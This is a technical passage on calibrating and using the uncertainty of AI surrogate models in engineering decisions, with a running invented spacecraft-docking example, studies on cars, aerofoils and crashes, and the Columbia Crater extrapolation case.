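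The estates are a more serious test. The ensemble detected them best, but under the normal assumption above, at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, it would still miss about half of them and dropout would miss about 86 percent. All three methods' standard deviations grew much less than their errors.

Intervals calibrated on fastbacks were therefore too narrow for other car shapes, by an amount that depended on the method. The Gaussian process's z-RMS rose from 1.00 on fastbacks to 1.21 on notchbacks and 1.34 on estates, where its 95 percent intervals covered 91.1 percent of the values. On estates, dropout's z-RMS was 1.13 and the ensemble's was 1.06. The order was the same for the Gaussian process and dropout when the team retrained them from three random starts.

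The ensemble could have both the lowest growth ratio and the most stable intervals because the two measures cover different channels. The growth ratio covers only pressure, while the z-RMS also includes the three friction channels, where the ensemble's relative errors were only 5 to 13 percent higher on estates than on fastbacks. A docking team whose decision depends mainly on pressure should not rely on an average that includes channels it doesn't use.

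The Gaussian process's epistemic variance, the part based on distance, was not a strong signal of either shift. On notchbacks, the epistemic standard deviation for pressure fell by 2 percent. On estates, the epistemic part alone had an AUROC of 0.684, compared with 0.719 for the total, so the added network that predicts residual variance helped with detection. NVIDIA advises engineers to score the two parts separately before they build a workflow on either. It also advises checking how well the features separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs before and after the small network compresses them, since compression may discard the information that marks an input as unusual.

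### Aerofoils at angles outside the trained range

The study's second test used AirFRANS, a data set of simulated airflow around aerofoils. Tangsali and colleagues trained the surrogates on 645 cases in which the angle of attack (the angle between the aerofoil and the oncoming air) ranged from −2.5 to 12.4 degrees. They calibrated the surrogates on 159 more cases in that range and tested them on 196 cases up to 2.5 degrees beyond either end. They did not train an ensemble for this data set.

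| | Gaussian process (total) | Concrete dropout |
|---|---|---|
| z-RMS inside the range, before scaling | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| z-RMS outside the range, after scaling | 4.66 | 2.05 |
| AUROC | 0.849 | 0.773 |
| Growth ratio | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Average relative error, inside the range | 8.5% | 18.1% |
| Average relative error, outside the range | 15.0% | 19.1% |

Inside the training range, the standard deviations from both methods were nearly the right size without any correction. A couple of degrees outside it, the errors were far larger than the standard deviations. A team that tested only inside the range would have missed this. If the standardised errors were normal, nominal 95 percent intervals would cover about 33 percent of the values for the Gaussian process and 66 percent for dropout.

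The Gaussian process nevertheless detected the shift well. The epistemic part of its uncertainty alone had an AUROC of 0.914, the highest in the study. Software that used the standard deviation only as an alarm would have caught many of these cases, but intervals calculated from it would have been badly misleading.

Dropout's better z-RMS outside the range is partly a side effect of poor accuracy. Its error was already 18 percent on cases inside the range and had little room to get worse, so a scale factor fitted to those large errors stayed roughly adequate. An ordinary network without uncertainty estimates had errors of 8.2 percent inside the range and 9.8 percent outside, better than either.

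The Gaussian process's growth ratio of 0.70 suggests a much milder problem than its z-RMS of 4.66. This can happen because the ratio compares averages, while a few points with large errors and small standard deviations can dominate the z-RMS. If 99 percent of points had a standardised error of 1 and the other 1 percent had an error of 46, the z-RMS would be 4.7. A team should therefore check where the intervals fail as well as how much the average uncertainty grew. Outside the training range, the predicted uncertainty was still some guide to where the errors were large. Its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.68 for the Gaussian process and 0.63 for dropout.

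### Crash designs inside the sampled range

Engineers had varied the thickness of 33 components by up to 20 percent, and the two crash runs with a strong rebound used designs within those limits, so they were not distribution shift in the usual sense. In these runs, the Gaussian process's errors were 3.5 times as large but its intervals were no wider, a growth ratio of 0.28. Dropout's errors were 1.8 times as large, but its calibrated standard deviation was 17 percent smaller.

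Two runs out of seven can't show how often this happens, but it could happen because a design can lie within every thickness range and still be a combination unlike any in the training data. With 33 thicknesses, dividing each range into a thin half and a thick half gives 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, combinations, and the surrogate trained on 135 runs. Tangsali and colleagues also point out that the hardest responses to predict can come from ordinary inputs. Two similar designs may behave quite differently in a strongly nonlinear crash.

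In the invented docking example, suppose the reported standard deviation of 0.05 N is right for ordinary firings, but the typical error for this firing is 3.5 times as large, about 0.18 N. The limit of 0.40 N is then less than one true standard deviation above the prediction. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that the solver's force exceeds the limit is about 20 percent, compared with the 0.13 percent implied by the reported figure.

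### Columbia and the Crater formula

Engineers have made a consequential prediction far outside a tool's test data before. In January 2003, about 81 seconds after the launch of the Space Shuttle Columbia, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage to the heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, or CAIB, describes the program and its use in detail. Crater was an empirical formula, not AI:

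p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ_P^0.27 · (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) · ρ_T^(1/6))

Here p is the penetration depth. L, d and ρ_P are the projectile's length, diameter and density, and V is the component of its velocity perpendicular to the surface. V* is the velocity needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. Apollo engineers devised the original equation in 1966 for tiny meteoroids, and engineers later adapted it to Shuttle tiles using tests with small pieces of ice and foam.

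| Input | Validated or tested range | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Foam density | 1 to 3 lb/ft³ | 2.4 lb/ft³ |
| Velocity | Up to 810 ft/s | About 700 ft/s |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches |
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |

Three of the inputs were in range, but the foam had a volume of about 20 litres, 400 times that of the largest test piece, which was about 50 cubic centimetres. One of the estimates the analysts used was 1,920 cubic inches (about 31 litres), or 640 times the test volume.

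*Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003), a set of slides dated 23 January, lists a Crater prediction of damage 4.7 inches deep at one location where the tile was at most 2.8 inches thick. According to CAIB, the engineers discounted this prediction because they regarded Crater as conservative. It had predicted deeper damage than actually occurred in tests with small projectiles, and its formula ignored the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. They concluded that the foam had not gone through the tile, and the slides indicated a safe return, subject to a thermal analysis still under way.

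The formula's apparent conservatism came from the same small tests, and nobody knew whether it held for a large block. The predicted depth also depended on an extrapolated value for the velocity needed to break the coating. Parker and colleagues list this velocity as 208 feet per second for a projectile of 3 cubic inches and assumed it was 33 feet per second for one of 1,920 cubic inches. In one of their calculations, doubling the assumed velocity reduced the predicted depth from 3.4 to 2.5 inches.

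The engineers used a similar formula for the wing's leading edge, which was made of reinforced carbon panels instead of tiles. The formula was calibrated on tests with ice in 1984 and predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. In one of the 15 impact scenarios, the foam hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that the foam would not penetrate at that angle because it is less dense than ice, although some were uncomfortable with the extrapolation.

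Columbia broke up on re-entry and its crew of seven died. According to the Board's findings, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the foam critically damaged the leading edge of the left wing, and Crater and NASA's other tools were inadequate for assessing debris damage. The aviation journalist Warwick reports that in a test that July, a 0.76-kilogram piece of foam made a hole about 40 centimetres square in a leading-edge panel.

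An AI surrogate can lead to a similar mistake because, like Crater, it runs quickly and has a good record on familiar cases. CAIB explains that slower structural codes could handle a wider range of projectiles, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them because checking them against tests would take time. Crater was available and fast. Using the overprediction measured on small projectiles to correct Crater's result is much like applying a scale factor derived from fastbacks to an estate car.

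The case also shows that noticing an unfamiliar input is not enough. The engineers' slides describe the flight condition as "significantly outside of test database", so they would have learned nothing new from an automatic range warning. They had no rule, set beforehand, for what to do in that situation. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, which might have settled the matter, but managers declined to obtain them.

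The comparison is limited because Crater gave no standard deviation, so Columbia doesn't show whether a surrogate's uncertainty would have grown. Crater's prediction was also alarming and people explained it away, whereas a surrogate may give a reassuring prediction that nobody questions. Finally, Crater modelled the tiles, not the panel where the fatal damage occurred, so believing its result would have helped only indirectly, by strengthening the case for photographs. The leading-edge analysis is the closer parallel, because the engineers extrapolated from ice to foam and reached a reassuring conclusion about the part that failed.

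### Range checks and geometry screens

Engineers can add checks that don't rely on the surrogate's standard deviation. NVIDIA's *Guardrails* describes several in PhysicsNeMo, all still experimental. The simplest records the range of values during training for each channel the network uses to encode general inputs, such as inlet velocity or density. It warns when a new case falls outside that range.

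A range check on the angle of attack would have caught all 196 of the unfamiliar aerofoil cases without a Gaussian process. A similar check on the car inputs would have missed every estate car, because the air speed and density were the same for all the cars. Range checks would also have missed the two difficult crash runs, whose thicknesses were all in range.

PhysicsNeMo can screen for unfamiliar shapes by reducing each three-dimensional shape to 22 numbers, including the position of its centre, its overall dimensions, its moments of inertia and its surface area. It fits a probability distribution to these numbers for the training shapes. By default, it warns about a new shape that is more unusual than 99 percent of the training shapes and rejects one that is more unusual than 99.9 percent. With only 100 training shapes, the two thresholds nearly coincide, because a shape is then rejected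 when it is more unusual than all 100.

An estate car's blunt rear end would probably change several of the 22 numbers, but a small antenna in the path of a plume would barely change any of them. The screen can also reject a shape whose unusual feature does not affect the force, such as a large panel on the far side of the client.

A third check runs inside the surrogate and compares the surrogate's learned summary of the shape with summaries stored from training. It calculates the average distance to the ten nearest ones and warns if that distance is more than 1.5 times the 99th percentile of the same measure among the training shapes. Learned features can respond to subtler differences than 22 fixed numbers can, but they bring back the risk of feature collapse. Engineers can adjust the factor of 1.5, but they need some shapes already known to be unfamiliar to tell whether it is strict enough.

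This built-in check prints a warning and lets the prediction continue, which is reasonable when an engineer is reading the output. On a spacecraft, the control software would have to receive the warning and be programmed to act on it. Otherwise, the firing would go ahead despite the warning.

These checks examine only the software's inputs. If a hinge has failed and the client's solar array is bent, but the software still uses the original drawing, every check will classify the shape as familiar. The surrogate may even correctly predict the force on the undamaged array.

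### Equation residuals and simpler models

Once the surrogate has made a prediction, software can test whether the predicted flow obeys the laws of physics. In a steady plume, for example, as much gas must leave any small volume as enters it:

∇ · (ρu) = 0

where ρ is the gas density, u is its velocity, and the left side measures the net outflow per unit volume. The residual is the amount by which the prediction departs from zero. PhysicsNeMo's example for airflow calculates residuals for the conservation of mass and of momentum after interpolating the prediction onto a mesh. NVIDIA suggests treating predictions with high residuals as less trustworthy.

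A low residual doesn't show that the prediction is right. Suppose a surrogate predicts the correct velocities everywhere but half the correct density. Halving the density also halves the net outflow, but the correct net outflow is zero, so the residual is still zero. If the force on the array is proportional to density, though, the surrogate will predict 0.25 N where the solver would give 0.50 N. To catch this error, the software must also compare the predicted density at the nozzle with the known density there.

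Residuals are harder to use for plumes than for cars. The usual momentum equation for airflow assumes the gas is a continuous fluid, and this assumption fails in the thin outer plume. DSMC results also contain random scatter, which is amplified when residuals are computed from differences between neighbouring cells, so even the training data would have residuals well above zero. NVIDIA warns that such residuals in the training data weaken the check. A surrogate that predicts only the total force can't be checked this way because it produces no flow field.

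The team could also compare the surrogate with a simpler model, such as Terracciano's view-factor method. Before the mission, they would calculate the force with both models for every solver run and record how much the results normally differ. Suppose the surrogate's force is between 0.8 and 1.3 times the simple model's in almost all of the runs. If the simple model then gives 0.60 N for a new client and the surrogate gives 0.25 N, the ratio is 0.42, and the team has good reason to hold the firing and investigate.

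The normal range has to depend on distance, because Terracciano's view factors lose accuracy at short distances. Very close to the client, a large disagreement may only mean that the simple model has failed. The comparison also can't reveal an error that both models share. Terracciano fitted his pressure correction to DSMC runs, so if those runs leave out droplets, the simple model does too, and the two forces may still agree closely.

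A surrogate's predictions can also be compared with each other. PhysicsNeMo has a sample workflow that describes the same shape with several different meshes and measures how much the prediction changes. If a different mesh of the same solar array changes the predicted force from 0.25 N to 0.35 N, the prediction is unreliable. If the force stays at 0.25 N, the surrogate is consistent, but the prediction may still be wrong.

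### Comparing a prediction with what the camera records

Sensors can detect differences that are missing from the software's stored inputs. The Stanford docking study that Tomaswick reported, *GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (Eddy, Ward and colleagues, 2026), includes a test of this. Its world model is a network that predicts the next camera image and the next measured position and velocity from recent measurements and thruster commands. The network was trained only on simulated approaches to the International Space Station, with no other visiting vehicle docked there.

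The test used 45 simulated approaches, 20 with a second capsule at the station and 25 without. The world model kept predicting an ordinary station, so the predicted and actual images differed most where the extra capsule was. A score based on this mismatch fell as the capsule grew larger in view. With one threshold on the score, the software classified 44 of the 45 approaches (98 percent) correctly.

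One error in 45 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12 percent. The team set the threshold using 25 normal approaches, apparently the same 25 it then classified, which would make the result look better than it would on new approaches. All 20 anomalies were the same large, conspicuous object, sometimes in positions where it could not physically have docked. A bent hinge or a loose sheet of insulation could be much harder to detect.

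The detector did not influence the planner that steered the spacecraft. The spacecraft hit the station in 39 percent of attempts to dock at ports from the training data and in 60 percent of attempts at new ports. Eddy and colleagues propose using the uncertainty to make the approach more cautious, but they have not yet done so.

The camera lets the software compare each prediction with an observation a moment later. A plume surrogate's prediction can't be checked this way before the thruster fires, because no sensor has yet measured the force. A camera could still show that the client doesn't match its drawing, which would be reason enough to distrust the surrogate's figure of 0.25 N.

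The change in the client's rotation after a short firing gives a rough check on the force. On the example satellite from the introduction, one second of the predicted 0.25 N changes the rotation by about 0.06 degrees per second. Eddy and colleagues assume that the visiting spacecraft can measure its own rotation to about 0.0006 degrees per second. If the client's gyroscopes are similar and its operator shares the data, a force twice as large as predicted would be easy to notice before the next firing. But this check can't prevent the first firing from exceeding the array's limit, because the array would have felt the full force by then.

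## From a predicted field to the number that decides

In the docking example, the surrogate predicts the total force on the solar array directly. Many surrogates instead predict a field, such as the pressure or heating at thousands of points on a surface, with a standard deviation at each point. The operator's limit applies to a single number, so the software must calculate a total force, a torque or a peak from the field. Adding up the predicted forces gives the predicted total. The standard deviation of that total also depends on how the errors at different points vary together, which the individual standard deviations don't show.

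### Adding up correlated errors

Suppose a mesh divides the array into N facets, and the error in the force on facet i is eᵢ. Every error has the same standard deviation σ, and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. A correlation of 1 means that two errors always rise and fall together, and independent errors have a correlation of 0. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

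Var(Σ eᵢ) = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²

σ_total = σ √(N[1 + (N − 1)ρ])

For an invented array with 10,000 facets and a standard deviation of 0.0223 millinewtons (mN) on each, the formula gives:

| Correlation between facets | Standard deviation of the total force |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0022 N |
| 0.0001 | 0.0032 N |
| 0.01 | 0.022 N |
| 0.05 | 0.050 N |
| 1 | 0.223 N |

Independent errors mostly cancel in the sum, but any error the facets share accumulates. A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to see in a plot of two facets' errors, yet it makes the total 22 times as uncertain as it would be if the errors were independent, because the covariances outnumber the variances by almost 10,000 to 1.

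Assuming independent errors also makes the calculated standard deviation depend on the mesh. If engineers split every facet into four, each new facet has a quarter of the force and a quarter of the error. The standard deviation then halves to 0.0011 N, even though the surrogate is unchanged. With a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation stays at 0.050 N.

Errors at different locations in a predicted physical field are usually correlated. If the surrogate gets the gas density at the nozzle slightly wrong, the error affects every facet the plume reaches. *Two-Step MV-DeepONet* (2026), which proposes a surrogate that predicts correlated errors, notes that uncertain inputs also cause correlation, because one disturbance in the input generally changes the output at many locations.

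For a torque, each facet's error is multiplied by its lever arm aᵢ, and the variance becomes

Var(Σ aᵢeᵢ) = σ²[(1 − ρ) Σ aᵢ² + ρ(Σ aᵢ)²]

For torque about a hinge at one end of the array, all the arms have the same sign and the second term dominates. For twist about the array's centre line, the arms on the two sides have opposite signs and add up to zero, so the shared error cancels and assuming independence would slightly overestimate the uncertainty. In practice, errors are more strongly correlated between nearby facets than between distant ones, so the cancellation is incomplete. A team therefore has to calculate the uncertainty of each decision quantity separately.

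### Drag in the car study

Tangsali and colleagues measured the effect of correlation on the drag coefficients of their 300 test cars. Drag is a weighted sum over the surface:

C_D = κ Σ Aᵢ [(nᵢ · d) pᵢ − τᵢ · d]

Here Aᵢ is the area of a surface cell, nᵢ the direction it faces, d the drag direction, pᵢ the pressure and τᵢ the friction force per unit area. The factor κ converts the force into a coefficient. The team first added the variances at each point, treating the errors as independent. For the ensemble and dropout, which produce several complete fields for each car, it then calculated the drag from each field and took the standard deviation of the results.

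For the ensemble, the second method gave a standard deviation 15 to 22 times as large as the first method did, depending on the body style. With 10,000 equal facets, the formula above gives the same ratios for correlations of 0.02 to 0.05. For dropout, the ratio was only about 1.1. The Gaussian process software gives a variance at each point but no covariances or sample fields, so the team could use only the first method for it.

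The factor of 1.1 shows only that the dropout surrogate's sample fields differ from one another nearly independently from point to point. One possible reason is that dropout layers commonly make a separate random selection at each surface point, so the variations average out over the car. The surrogate's real errors may still be correlated, and if they are, calculating drag from whole dropout fields will still give a standard deviation that is too small.

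Errors in the field were also a poor guide to errors in drag. A single network had a pressure error of 23 percent on fastbacks but a drag error of only 4.4 percent, presumably because errors on different parts of the car partly cancelled. Averaging five networks reduced the pressure error to 21 percent but raised the drag error to 5.7 percent.

No method's drag uncertainty followed the actual drag errors consistently enough for Tangsali and colleagues to rank the methods. Random variation between training runs did not explain this. When the drag uncertainties were calculated by the first method, their rank correlation between runs was at least 0.89 for both the Gaussian process and dropout. The same cars kept getting high uncertainties, but they were not reliably the cars with the largest drag errors.

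NVIDIA warns that no uncertainty method can rank a constant bias, because every case shares it. Suppose a surrogate underestimates every plume force by 0.05 N, and two firings have additional errors of −0.01 N and +0.02 N. The total errors are −0.06 N and −0.03 N. The second firing has the larger additional error but the smaller total error, so an uncertainty estimate that ranks the additional errors correctly will rank the total errors in the wrong order. A team can measure the bias by averaging the signed errors on held-out solver runs, then subtract it from the surrogate's predictions. If the additional errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 N, 100 independent runs give the bias with a standard error of 0.005 N.

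### Peaks

The limit may apply to the highest pressure or heating anywhere on a surface. The peak of a noisy predicted field tends to be too high, because the maximum tends to fall where the error is positive. Suppose 100 facets all have a true pressure of 0.10 pascals, and the predictions have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 pascals. The largest of the 100 errors averages 2.5 standard deviations, so the predicted peak averages 0.125 pascals. With 10,000 facets, it averages 0.139 pascals. Correlation between the errors reduces this bias, because an error shared by all the facets doesn't affect which one has the highest prediction.

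The same bias affects DSMC, the molecular simulation used for plumes, because its results contain random scatter. A surrogate that smooths out the scatter may predict a lower peak than the solver and be closer to the solver's long-run average. But a surrogate can also smooth away a real peak, and a comparison with a single solver run may not show which has happened. Repeating the solver run with different random numbers would help, because a real peak stays in the same place.

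Averaging an ensemble's fields can understate the peak. Suppose five networks each predict a peak of 0.10 pascals, but on different facets, and each predicts 0.04 pascals on the facets where the other four predict their peaks. The highest value in the average field is then only 0.052 pascals, although every network predicts a peak of 0.10. To avoid this, the software should find the peak in each field and then calculate the mean and spread of those peaks.

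Intervals with good coverage across a field may still miss its peak. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025), a guide to a family of surrogates that predict whole fields, describes a method in which a second network estimates the size of the error at each point. Conformal calibration then rescales these estimates to guarantee, with a chosen probability, that the intervals cover at least a chosen fraction of the points. If that fraction is 95 percent, the values at up to 500 of the 10,000 facets can lie outside their intervals, and the peak may be one of them. A team that needs a bound on the peak can instead calibrate on the difference between the solver's peak and the surrogate's.

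### Repeated firings

Some effects build up over a docking, such as deposits on solar cells and the angular momentum that the client's reaction wheels have to absorb. If each of n firings has an independent error with standard deviation σ_ind, and all of them share an unknown bias with standard deviation σ_bias, the total has the standard deviation

σ_total = √(nσ_ind² + n²σ_bias²)

The independent part grows with the square root of the number of firings, and the bias grows in proportion to it.

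Suppose the 0.05 N standard deviation in the docking example combines, in quadrature, an error of 0.04 N that is independent between firings and an error of 0.03 N that all firings share. Twenty-five one-second firings at 0.25 N deliver a total impulse of 6.25 newton-seconds. The standard deviation of that total is 0.78 newton-seconds, whereas it would be 0.25 if all the errors were independent. With a lever arm of four metres about the centre of mass, the firings deliver an angular momentum of 25 newton-metre-seconds, with a standard deviation of 3.1 instead of 1.0.

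The shared part is likely to be large when the firings are similar. An ordinary trained surrogate always gives the same prediction for the same inputs, so repeated firings from nearly the same position will have nearly the same surrogate error. Valve timing errors, by contrast, may change with every pulse.

### Sampling uncertain inputs

The surrogate also needs the range to the client and the direction of the thruster, which the spacecraft's sensors measure only approximately. The usual way to account for this is Monte Carlo sampling. The software draws a range and a pointing angle from distributions that describe the sensor errors, runs the surrogate, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. If the range and pointing errors are correlated, the software has to draw both values from a joint distribution. The spread of the predicted forces then shows the effect of the uncertain inputs.

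A quicker method, called perturbation, assumes that the output changes in a straight line with each input. For independent input errors, it gives

Var(y) ≈ Σ (∂y/∂xᵢ)² σᵢ²

In the docking example, the force changes by about 0.125 N per metre at a range of four metres, so a standard deviation of 0.2 metres gives the 0.025 N already in the error budget. The perturbation method needs only one run at the expected position and one more for each uncertain input, but it can miss sudden changes. Suppose the force stays constant until the thruster is 2 degrees off, then jumps because the dense core of the plume reaches the array. The slope at the expected angle is zero, so the method gives zero uncertainty from pointing. With sampling, if the standard deviation is 1 degree, about 2 percent of the draws would fall beyond the jump.

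Surrogate error affects both methods. If h(X) is the solver's force for random inputs X and ε(X) is the surrogate error, the spread of the surrogate's predictions is given by

Var[h(X) + ε(X)] = Var[h(X)] + Var[ε(X)] + 2 Cov[h(X), ε(X)]

Surrogate errors unrelated to the force make the inputs seem to matter more than they do. A surrogate that smooths the solver's response has the opposite effect, because it underestimates high forces and overestimates low ones. Taking more samples doesn't correct either problem.

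Slopes are especially sensitive to small errors in the surrogate. Suppose the surrogate follows the solver closely except for a ripple of 0.01 N that repeats every 0.2 metres of range. The ripple's slope reaches 0.31 N per metre, two and a half times the true slope. Perturbation with a very small step could give a standard deviation anywhere from zero to 0.088 N, depending on where on the ripple it starts. Sampling would give about 0.026 N, close to the correct 0.025 N.

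The team can repeat the sampling for each network in an ensemble. The spread within each set of samples comes from the inputs, and the differences between the sets come from disagreement between the networks. Comparing the two helps the team decide whether to get better sensors or do more solver runs.

### The tether-net study

Liu, Boonrath and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Space Debris Capture with Active Tether-Net Systems*, applied these methods to both a solver and a set of surrogates. In the simulation, a spacecraft launches a net to wrap around a spinning rocket stage 11 metres long. The net has a small thruster unit at each of its four corners. The team varied the target's position and calculated the fuel used and a capture quality index. The index is low when the closed net is similar in size to the target and close to its centre, and values below 2.5 indicate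 a successful capture.

The perturbation method needed four solver runs for a position error with a standard deviation of 2.77 metres along each axis. With fixed thruster settings, its mean and variance for fuel were close to those from 1,000 random samples, but its mean and variance for capture quality were far off because the sampled values had a long upper tail. The agreement was better with a trained control policy that set the thrust and made most captures succeed.

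The surrogate version consists of three networks in sequence. The first predicts the paths of the thruster units, and the other two use those paths to predict the fuel and the capture quality. An error in the first network therefore passes into the others. Liu and colleagues trained the later networks on predicted paths instead of the solver's, so that the later networks could learn to compensate for the first one's errors.

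The surrogates evaluated 20,000 cases in about five seconds. Liu and colleagues estimate that the solver would have needed at least 37,500 hours, but their stated 6 to 15 minutes per run implies 2,000 to 5,000 hours. Even at 2,000 hours, the solver would take over a million times as long as the surrogates.

The surrogates did less well at identifying which inputs mattered. The team calculated Sobol indices, which measure how much of the output's variance comes from each input, alone or in combination with others. With the control policy, the surrogates' indices were much worse than the solver's, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the surrogates weren't accurate enough in the capture phase. The solver's indices also had sampling errors, and one share came out at 103 percent.

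The team calls the surrogates' perturbation results promising, but the 1,000 samples it used to check them also came from the surrogates. Agreement between the results and the samples shows that the linear approximation works for the surrogates, but it can't show that their slopes match the solver's.

### When the inputs have no known probabilities

Sampling requires a probability distribution for the inputs, and a team may know only that the range lies between 3.6 and 4.4 metres. Faza, Wauters and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification*, recommend intervals when data are scarce or assumptions about probability are unreliable. The software then searches for the lowest and highest output among all the permitted inputs:

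y_L = min f(x) and y_U = max f(x), for x_L ≤ x ≤ x_U

Under the inverse-square rule, the force in the docking example lies between 0.21 N and 0.31 N, with no probability assigned to any value in between. Checking the two ends of the distance range is enough here because the force always falls with distance. If an output rises and falls, the software also has to search inside the range. For a field, it has to repeat the process at every point.

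The surrogate's errors also carry over into the search results. In a one-dimensional test by Faza and colleagues, intervals from a search over an ordinary surrogate covered on average only 43 to 47 percent of the true intervals. They attribute this to the surrogate, which predicted only the average response, while the true intervals included noise. The comparison is therefore harsher than one with a noise-free solver.

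The alternative is a network that takes an input interval and returns an output interval directly. In the same test, even the slowest of these networks was about a thousand times faster than the search. With 100 training examples, the best network covered about 93 percent of the true intervals, but those examples were themselves intervals. For a plume, engineers might need many solver runs to create each one.

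Another technique calculates bounds through the network layer by layer. The bounds are guaranteed to contain the network's output, but the guarantee doesn't cover the solver's output. They can also be too wide to be useful. When Faza and colleagues trained a network only on the midpoints of the intervals, the simplest version of this technique gave intervals about three times as wide as the true ones.

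### Getting the uncertainty of the decision quantity

When a decision depends on a predicted field, a team can sample whole fields, model the covariance, or train a surrogate to predict the decision quantity directly. Sampling whole fields works for totals, torques and peaks because the software runs the same calculation on each field, and it needs no new training if the team already has an ensemble. But an ensemble of five networks gives only five values, so their standard deviation has a large sampling error. The correlations in the samples may also differ from those in the real errors.

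A covariance model describes explicitly how the errors vary together. A full table for 10,000 facets has about 50 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred solver runs. *Two-Step MV-DeepONet* instead expresses the field as a combination of learned patterns and models the covariance of their coefficients. With 20 patterns, the table has only 210 distinct entries. The software can calculate the variance of a total force or torque directly from this smaller table, but it still has to draw sample fields for a peak. The result leaves out any error that the patterns can't represent.

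A surrogate trained on the decision quantity avoids the problem of combining errors across the surface. NVIDIA offers a version that condenses the features of a whole shape into one vector and predicts a single number, such as drag, with a Gaussian process. Its variance comes from errors in that number. However, each solver run provides only one training value instead of thousands, and the surrogate can't show where on the surface the prediction is weak. It also learns one noise level for the whole data set, so the noise part of its uncertainty is the same for easy and difficult cases. If the operator changes the limit from total force to hinge torque, the team has to retrain the surrogate, although the new training values can be calculated from stored solver fields. NVIDIA suggests training the single-number and field versions on a shared main network as a compromise.

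Whichever approach the team chooses, it should calibrate the decision quantity itself. In the invented array, even if the standard deviation at every facet were exactly right, treating the errors as independent would make the uncertainty in the total 22 times too small. The crash study by Tangsali and colleagues shows a milder version of the problem. They used the same scale factors for dropout over the whole car and at the 185 points around the driver and passenger. After scaling, the uncertainty was too small over the whole car (z-RMS 1.22) and slightly too large at those points (z-RMS 0.91).

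## Choosing an action under a stated uncertainty

To decide whether to fire, the docking team needs both a calibrated standard deviation for the total force and a rule for how much risk is acceptable. No surrogate can supply that rule, because it depends on the value of the solar array, the cost of a delay and who bears the loss.

### Two rules for accepting a risk

The simpler rule puts a fixed ceiling on the probability of exceeding the limit. If F is the real force, L is the limit and p_max is the highest probability the operator accepts, the spacecraft may fire when

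P(F > L) ≤ p_max

If the errors are normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, this is the same as requiring

μ + kσ ≤ L

where μ is the predicted force and k depends only on p_max. For a ceiling of 1 percent, k is 2.33. The product kσ is the margin, and the software only has to do one multiplication and one addition.

The other rule compares expected losses. Let D be the cost of damaging the array and C the cost of holding, which here means backing away and trying again later. If exceeding the limit always causes the damage, firing has an expected loss of P(F > L) × D. The spacecraft should hold when that is more than C, so it may fire when

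P(F > L) ≤ C/D

The two rules agree when p_max equals C/D. If holding costs $200,000 and damage costs $20 million, C/D is 1 percent. An operator who chooses a 1 percent ceiling therefore implicitly treats damage as 100 times as costly as holding.

Comparing expected losses and setting a ceiling on the chance of damage can lead to different decisions when holding is also dangerous. Suppose backing away has a 3 percent chance of causing the same $20 million of damage, because the client is rotating and its antenna may swing into the escape path. The expected loss from holding is then $200,000 plus $600,000, or $800,000. A firing with a 3.7 percent chance of damage has an expected loss of $740,000, so it is slightly better. A 1 percent ceiling would forbid both actions, leaving the software with no permitted choice.

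Unlike the ceiling, the expected-loss rule can also account for severity. Exceeding the limit by 0.01 N may do nothing, while exceeding it by 0.2 N may break a hinge, and the rule can assign each a different cost. But the rule needs credible cost estimates, and it treats a 1 percent chance of losing $20 million as equal to a certain loss of $200,000. A small operator that would go bankrupt if it destroyed a client's satellite has good reason to accept less risk than the rule allows.

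Whichever rule it uses, the team has to specify whether the probability applies to one firing or to the whole mission. If each of 25 firings has a 1 percent risk of exceedance, the chance of at least one exceedance is about 22 percent if the errors are independent and can reach 25 percent if they are not. To keep the total at most 1 percent however the errors are related, the team can allow 0.04 percent per firing, which raises the multiplier k from 2.33 to 3.35.

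### The docking decision

In the invented example, the surrogate predicts 0.25 N, the limit is 0.40 N, and the operator allows a 1 percent chance of exceeding the limit in this firing. All the errors in the table are normally distributed. The full standard deviation of 0.084 N comes from the error budget, which includes the solver's own errors, uncertain inputs and variation between firings.

| What the calculation includes | Standard deviation | Chance of exceeding 0.40 N | Decision |
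|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate error only | 0.05 N | 0.13% | Fire |
| All the errors in the budget | 0.084 N | 3.7% | Hold |
| All the errors, after a solver run confirms 0.25 N | 0.067 N | 1.3% | Hold |
| All the errors, after a test halves the solver's error | 0.066 N | 1.1% | Hold |
| All the errors, after both the solver run and the test | 0.042 N | 0.02% | Fire |

The reported uncertainty alone would allow the firing by a wide margin. Including the other errors makes the probability 27 times as high, so the spacecraft should hold, even though the prediction and the surrogate have not changed.

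A solver run removes only the surrogate's share of the uncertainty, not the share from droplets or late valves. Even if the solver gives 0.25 N, the chance of exceeding the limit is still 1.3 percent. That chance falls to 1 percent or less only if the solver gives 0.244 N or less. If the surrogate's stated uncertainty of 0.05 N is right, the probability of such a result is 45 percent, so the team can tell before starting a 48-hour run that it will probably not clear the firing.

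A test that compares the solver with measurements reduces a different part of the uncertainty budget. If the test shows no bias and cuts the solver's standard deviation from 0.06 N to 0.03 N, the test and the solver run are enough together, though neither is enough alone.

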